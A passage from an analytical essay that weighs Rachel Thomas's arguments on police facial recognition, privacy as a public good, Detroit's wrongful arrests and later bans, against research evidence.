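Thomas also worries about a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful acts because they are, or may be, watched. During the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, she writes, long queues formed at subway machines as people paid cash for paper tickets instead of using smart cards that could show where they had been. She asks whether fewer people would have protested without that option. The queues show that fear of tracking changed how these people travelled, but they still went to the protests. Facial recognition is also harder to avoid than a smart card. The closest equivalent of a paper ticket is a mask, and Hong Kong's government banned masks at protests that October.

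Studies of internet surveillance have found effects on what people read and say. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US internet surveillance. Views fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the comparison. In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them about government monitoring and then asked whether they would use Facebook to discuss US air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to express a view they thought was unpopular, but mainly if they believed the surveillance was justified.

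Those studies concern reading and writing online. Martin Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition and unrest in China, using almost three million government purchasing contracts and records of more than 9,000 protests and similar events. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. Good weather usually brings more people out to protest, but it had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. This is the strongest evidence for Thomas's fear. However, the study can't separate people who stayed at home from people whom police had already detained, and Chinese protesters risk far more than American ones. In the United States, surveys suggest that at least 15 million people joined the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, when police use of facial recognition was already well known. Some people may still have stayed away because of it, but nobody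 has a good estimate of how many.

### Unequal exposure

Thomas argues that surveillance does the most harm to people who are already marginalised. She cites *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), a Georgetown study by Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle, for the claim that half of all Americans appear in police face databases. The study counted 117 million adults, about half of American adults but only 36 per cent of all Americans. The figure is high because many states let police search driving licence photographs. It therefore shows how widely police could search, but not that they searched unequally.

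The inequality comes mainly from arrest photographs, which can enter a database even if no conviction follows. The campaign site Privacy SOS points out that if police arrest people of colour more often, even where crime rates are similar, arrest databases will include a disproportionate number of them. In 2019 about 27 per cent of people arrested by US police were Black, roughly twice the Black share of the population.

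In simplified form, NIST's formula for the expected number of false matches within a group is *p* × *f* × *n*, where *p* is the number of searches for people from that group who aren't in the database, *f* is the false match rate within the group and *n* is the number of its members in the database. If software is equally accurate for everyone, but one group has twice as many such searches and twice as many members in the database as another group of the same size, the first group can expect four times as many false matches. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't produce equal harm, which is why Thomas says that checking error rates for each group is necessary but not enough.

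Her other examples don't involve facial recognition. She contrasts the simple online form for Medicare, which covers people over 65, with the questions that officials ask a low-income mother on Medicaid about her lovers, hygiene and failings as a parent. She also quotes the journalist Ciara Byrne on benefit programmes that require home visits, drug tests or fingerprints. Officials have to ask some extra questions for Medicaid, because it depends on income and Medicare mostly doesn't, but they don't need to know about someone's lovers to check their income. The examples show how intrusive these programmes can be, but not how common such questions are.

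Thomas places this in the longer history of surveillance that Bedoya describes, in which the powerful watch people they consider "less than". The FBI's wiretaps on Martin Luther King fit this pattern, as do the identity cards and gang files in Thomas's other examples. Tax audits and the FBI's search for the Capitol rioters fit it less well, so the pattern is a recurring danger but doesn't describe every use of surveillance.

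### The case for police use

Defenders of the technology can fairly reply that it has become much more accurate. NIST's Patrick Grother describes "broad durable gains" in data that runs to 2026, but warns that some users still rely on old algorithms. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells the software, says that NIST's latest tests ranked it first for searching a database of 12 million people, and that its errors on border photographs had fallen by more than 40 per cent since 2025. Better software addresses Thomas's argument about errors, but it strengthens her argument about accurate use, because police have more power over a protest when they can identify more of the marchers.

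Human review also addresses only errors, and it is less reliable than it sounds. The sheriff's office in Oregon told Gizmodo that it treated results as leads and didn't let investigators act on a match alone. In 2015, David White and colleagues tested people on lists of similar faces that passport software had produced. Students got more than half of the adult cases wrong, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specially trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Reviewers have a harder task when the software is good at finding lookalikes, so a department that relies on human review needs specialists and evidence from outside the photograph.

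The best reply to the argument that accurate use causes harm is that it helps solve crimes, which is its purpose. The same sheriff's office credited Rekognition with dozens of arrests from more than 1,000 searches in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. London's Metropolitan Police, which scans crowds for people on a watchlist, reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and only ten false alerts from more than three million faces, though eight of the ten involved Black people.

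Arrest counts don't show how many of those people police would have caught anyway. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues tried to measure the effect on crime by comparing 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020. They found less homicide and other serious violence where police had adopted facial recognition, and no wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. An earlier study of arrests more broadly, by Johnson and other colleagues, linked the technology to wider racial gaps. Cities that buy it may differ in other ways, so neither result is conclusive. But if facial recognition prevents murders, that could outweigh some of the harms Thomas describes.

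The last reply is that good rules would be enough. POGO proposes a law requiring human review, independent testing and limits on how much weight a match can carry as evidence. Those rules deal with errors, but protecting protesters takes a different kind, such as a ban on using face searches to track political activity. *The Perpetual Line-Up*, the study Thomas relies on, recommended regulation of this sort, along with warrants for searches of licence photographs. So in principle, rules can answer both of her arguments.

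Police often don't have such rules or don't follow them. Of the 52 agencies that the Georgetown researchers found using facial recognition, only one expressly prohibited officers from using it to track people engaged in protected speech. New Orleans passed a law in 2022 that limited face searches to specific suspects in violent crimes, but *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that the city's officers had been getting automatic phone alerts from a private network of cameras that scanned the faces of everyone who walked past.

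## Privacy as a public good and the policies she supported

Police collect most face photographs without permission. Companies usually ask for it by making people tick a box before they can use an app, and American privacy law largely treats that as sufficient consent. Thomas disagrees because people can't secure privacy through careful individual choices, any more than they can secure clean air that way, which is why Tufekci compares the two.

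### What one person's data reveals about others

Tufekci's example is Strava, an app that records people's exercise. In November 2017 it published a world map of its users' movements, built from about three trillion GPS points. Two months later, security analysts noticed that the map showed the locations of American military bases, because many soldiers used the app. In her column, which also appeared in Gulf News as *How data breach can profile and track you down*, Tufekci adds that the map may have exposed a CIA annex in Mogadishu.

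One soldier's run would have revealed little, but the outline of a base appeared when Strava combined many runs in places where hardly anyone else used the app. This exposed everyone stationed there, including people who had never installed the app. Strava hadn't foreseen this, so it couldn't have warned users when they signed up.

Tufekci adds that software can infer things people never disclosed. Researchers have used Facebook "likes" to predict users' sexual orientation, drug use and political views. The software learns patterns from people who disclose such things, then applies them to people who don't. Thomas gives the simpler example of someone who refuses to buy a Ring doorbell but still appears in the neighbours' footage. In each case, a company gets one person's consent, but someone else also loses privacy.

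### Why people share anyway

Suppose 1,000 people can each gain $5 by sharing their data, and each person who shares costs every other person one cent (invented figures). If *k* of the others share, someone who also shares ends up with 5 − 0.01*k* dollars, and someone who refuses with −0.01*k*. Sharing always leaves a person $5 better off than refusing, so everyone shares. Then *k* is 999, and each person loses $4.99. Anyone who alone refused would have lost $9.99.

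Nobody in this example is careless or misinformed, so a clearer privacy notice would change nothing. The example also weakens the common objection that most Americans don't value their privacy very much. *Zeynep Tufekci's Facebook solution* (2018), a reply to Tufekci on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests starting from that premise. People do give data away for very little, but the people in the example do too, even though they would all be better off if nobody could share.

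*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea in a formal model, introduced with an example of two people and a platform that wants their data. The platform values information about each person at 1, while the first person values privacy at ½ and the second at *v*. The first person sells, because the platform will pay more than ½. If the two are so alike that data about one reveals nearly everything about the other, the second then has almost no privacy left to protect, and so will sell for almost nothing. The second person's sale exposes the first in the same way, so the first person's price also falls to almost nothing.

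When the two are nearly identical, the total gain is proportional to (1 − ½) + (1 − *v*), or 1.5 − *v*. The trade does more harm than good if *v* is above 1.5, but it still happens at a price near zero. So a low price for data is poor evidence that people don't care about privacy.

Sharing can also help other people. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, point out that drivers who share their location tell others about traffic. Hombert (2021), in *Privacy As A Public Good*, gives the example of lung scans that train software to detect cancer. If the figures were reversed, so that sharing cost a person $5 but saved each of the others one cent, nobody would share, and the group would miss out on $4.99 for every person who held back. Tufekci's argument therefore supports deciding collectively, which in medicine might mean collecting more data.

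### Public good or spillover harm?

In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. Clean air is a public good, but much of privacy isn't, because a hospital can protect one patient's records and leak another's, and people with more money can buy more privacy. The term fits better for shared conditions, such as being able to walk through a city where no one tracks faces, because everyone there has that freedom and one person's use of it doesn't reduce anyone else's.

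*Privacy as a Public Good* (Fairfield and Engel, 2015) says only that privacy has aspects of a public good. Its reasoning depends on negative externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. "Spillover harm" is a plainer term, and it describes Strava, doorbells and predictions from other people's data more accurately than "public good" does. The other side can also easily use the "public good" label. AEI's *Does Privacy Regulation Compromise the Public Good* (2024) applies the same economic test to information itself, which many people can use at once and is hard to keep from anyone.

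The case for collective action holds under either label, because individual choices produce too little privacy in both cases. Which harms count as spillovers matters more. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes a disagreement about this at a Federal Trade Commission workshop. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar counts only harm to bystanders or society, with Strava as the model case, and thinks a customer whom a seller charges more has simply made a bad deal. The privacy scholar Alessandro Acquisti counts price discrimination too. On Ben-Shahar's view, Tufekci's argument would justify rules about military locations but few of the rules people want for online shopping.

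The public-good argument also doesn't prove that governments have to act. Fairfield and Engel note that people in experiments cooperate much more than standard theory predicts, especially when they can communicate and impose penalties. Such cooperation could work for parents who agree not to post photographs of one another's children, but it is hard to imagine among billions of Facebook users who will never meet. Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, suggests that companies have their own reason to accept limits, because users' trust, like a fishery, can collapse if everyone exploits it.

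Technical protection can fail for the same reason as consent. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance*, Kasy considers differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Suppose job applicants use it to report safely whether they plan to have children. An employer can still learn which kinds of applicant tend to have children, predict each applicant's plans from public details, and reject likely parents. Each answer was safe to give, but the applicants as a group are worse off. An applicant who withheld an answer wouldn't have been protected either because, as Autor (2026) writes in a review of Kasy's book, you are "close to a redundant data point for predicting yourself". Kasy proposes letting randomly chosen panels of the people concerned make binding decisions about how organisations use their data.

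### The rules she endorsed

In April 2018 Thomas listed four rules that Tufekci had proposed and said she agreed with them:

1. Companies may collect personal data only from people who clearly opt in.
2. People may see all the data a company has collected on them, which for Tufekci includes the company's guesses about them.
3. Companies may use data only for stated purposes and for a set time.
4. The law should regulate how companies use data in aggregate.

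The first rule fits awkwardly with Tufekci's argument, because everyone in the $5 example would opt in. It may still help, since many people never change a default. The third and fourth rules address spillovers more directly because they limit what companies can do even when customers consent. Tufekci imagines a company that pays people a little for their health information. Each deal might look fair, but a company with records on a billion people could threaten them in ways none of them foresaw.

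Marginal Revolution objects that this is speculation, and that purpose limits lead to long consent forms that nobody reads. It also asks why anyone would trust government, "one of the biggest violators of our privacy", to regulate. This is a serious problem for Thomas because many of her own examples involve governments, and she would have to answer that the state needs rules too.

Tufekci also wanted more competition. In *We Already Know How to Protect Ourselves From Facebook*, published in The New York Times, she proposed making companies return people's data in a form they could take elsewhere. Thomas quoted the idea in support of regulating monopolies. Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't correct the low price of data and may make the problem worse. They prefer an intermediary that removes what each person's data reveals about others before passing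 it on.

The four rules are broad, but in the same month Thomas endorsed Alvaro Bedoya's case for narrow laws. Bedoya, a former Senate staffer, argued that lobbyists can more easily make a broad law meaningless, so campaigners might do better with specific targets such as stalking apps or police facial recognition. The two approaches are compatible, though a narrow law won't cover a use that nobody has thought of yet, which was the problem with Strava. Thomas also supports "thoughtful regulation" in general. She cites car safety standards and civil rights laws as examples of rules that improved people's lives, and argues that stable rules can encourage innovation.

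Her call for expiry dates on pandemic tracking applies Tufekci's third rule to governments. The need for such limits soon became clear in Singapore, where the government had told people that its TraceTogether app was only for tracing Covid-19 contacts. In January 2021, a minister confirmed that police could get the data for criminal investigations, and Parliament then restricted their access to seven categories of serious crime.

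Thomas recommended the Safe Face Pledge to companies. Joy Buolamwini created the pledge with Georgetown's privacy centre. Signatories promised to value human life, dignity and rights, address harmful bias, be transparent, and build these commitments into their business. In *16 Things You Can Do to Make Tech More Ethical, part 3*, Thomas (2019) praised three early signatories, Robbie.AI, Yoti and Simprints, but wrote that the pledge didn't remove the need for regulation.

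Thomas set out four principles for governments in January 2020. One of them, listening to local communities, draws on a case in Oakland. In 2013 the city planned a surveillance centre with facial recognition, licence plate readers and more than 700 cameras in schools and public housing. Brian Hofer, who had never been inside City Hall, joined other residents in opposing it. The city scaled the plan back sharply and set up a privacy commission.

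Thomas draws on Elizabeth Joh when she warns against letting companies settle policy questions through product design. Joh's example is the police body camera, where the manufacturer often decides whether officers can switch it off and who can see the video. Thomas reports that one company, Axon, had relationships with 17,000 of the 18,000 US police departments, so a city that dislikes Axon's choices may have few alternatives.

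In that post, Thomas also warns against reducing these debates to for and against, though five months earlier she had welcomed outright bans on police facial recognition as successes. The two views are consistent if a ban is one decision a community might reach after proper discussion. But then she would also have to accept a community's informed decision to allow the technology, and she doesn't say what would make such a decision legitimate.

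### Detroit

Detroit is her main example of a city that ignored its residents. Thomas wrote in August 2019 that police there had used facial recognition for nearly two years without the required approval of the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, until a Georgetown study drew attention to it. Hicks and White (2019), who worked for the board, date the software contract to 2017 in *Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition*. Associated Press (2019) dates the software's use to 2018, which would make the period somewhat shorter. Hicks and White also record that police sent the board a draft policy in January 2019, four months before the study appeared. Even so, police used the software long before anyone approved rules for it.

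Protesters crowded into board meetings that summer, and police arrested a commissioner at one of them. According to Bridge Michigan's *Detroit Police opt for safety over privacy, as facial recognition approved* (2019), the police chief, James Craig, responded by proposing to ban use on live video and dismiss officers who misused the system. Security Today's *Board Approves Detroit Police's Limited Use of Facial Recognition Software* (2019) reported that the board approved a revised policy, which allowed searches only with still images of people suspected of violent crimes or home invasion. The policy also prohibited use for immigration enforcement, according to Metro Times.

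The Board of Police Commissioners approved the technology on 19 September 2019, by eight votes to three (Cwiek, 2019, *Detroit police commissioners approve facial recognition policy*), although Thomas attributes the approval to the city council. Residents elect seven of the board's 11 members, so they had some representation, but ACLU (2019) criticised the board for voting without public comment. A year later, the council voted six to three to renew the software contract. The state legislature never passed the five-year moratorium that Thomas had mentioned as a sign of progress.

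Thomas, crediting Tawana Petty, contrasts Detroit, which is 79 per cent Black, with San Francisco (5 per cent) and Oakland (25 per cent), and concludes that a city's racial composition strongly affects how it uses technology. Three cities are too few to establish that, and Jackson, Mississippi, where about four in five residents are Black, banned police facial recognition in August 2020.

The strongest evidence against Detroit's system came from the wrongful arrests of three Black people. Police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 over a snatched phone, although he had tattoos on his arms and the thief did not. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams in front of his family over watches stolen from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. In 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant.

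Police requested the Williams search before the board's policy took effect. The policy would have ruled it out because shoplifting isn't a violent crime, but it allowed the search that led to Woodruff. It also required three staff members to agree on a match, which is little protection when the software has found a convincing lookalike. In both cases police then put the person's photograph in a line-up, and a witness chose it. The witness's choice wasn't separate evidence, because the software had already selected someone who resembled the suspect.

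Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 and change its rules. Police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search or a line-up that follows directly from one. They must also train officers and review cases back to 2017 in which they used the technology to get an arrest warrant. These rules address what went wrong in the arrests much better than the 2019 policy did, but they came only after a lawsuit.

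### Whether cameras make people safer

Project Green Light, the live video network that Petty criticised, is separate from facial recognition, though police can run a face search on a still from its footage. It began with eight petrol stations in 2016. The city later reported that violent crime at those sites had fallen by 48 per cent compared with 2015. That figure is weak evidence, because places chosen after a bad year often improve anyway. Giovanni Circo and Edmund McGarrell of Michigan State University made a better comparison, between participating businesses and similar ones outside the programme. They found some reduction in property crime but no clear reduction in violence.

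Research elsewhere has had similar results. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies and combined the results of 76. Crime fell by about 13 per cent in places with cameras relative to places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, at 37 per cent, but the cameras had no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes did better when staff watched the cameras actively and police combined them with other measures, as Green Light does. So Thomas's claim that surveillance doesn't keep us safer is too broad when applied to theft, but reasonable for the violence that people in Detroit most wanted to stop.

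Crime figures leave out part of what Petty meant by "Security is not safety". The porch chair idea she recommended comes from Milwaukee, where in 1980 young people offered chairs to neighbours who would sit outside while children walked to and from school. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on crime. The closest good test is a randomised trial in Philadelphia, where Charles Branas and colleagues (2018) studied 541 vacant lots and had some of them cleaned up and planted. In the poorest neighbourhoods, gun violence fell by 29 per cent around the improved lots. Across the city, people living near those lots were much less worried about going outside and spent more time socialising outdoors. The trial didn't compare planting with cameras, but it supports Petty's view that a neighbourhood can become safer without more surveillance.

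### Bans, biometric laws and the pledge since 2019

Thomas publicised most of these measures, but there is no evidence that she caused any of them. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, all banned city use of facial recognition in 2019. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had tried to get around the ban at least five times by asking other agencies to run face searches for them. That year the city's voters let police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before getting approval for a policy.

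Illinois's biometric privacy law, which Thomas called one of the strongest in the country, requires companies to get consent before they collect a face scan. People can sue under it, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2024 the state limited damages to one award per person instead of one per scan. The law doesn't apply to government agencies, so it doesn't directly restrict police searches. The Safe Face Pledge closed in 2021 without signing up Amazon, Microsoft or IBM, which supports Thomas's warning that the pledge couldn't replace regulation.

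The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned companies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime. Identifying peaceful protesters isn't one of the exceptions. The Act has looser rules for searches of recorded footage, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those rules.
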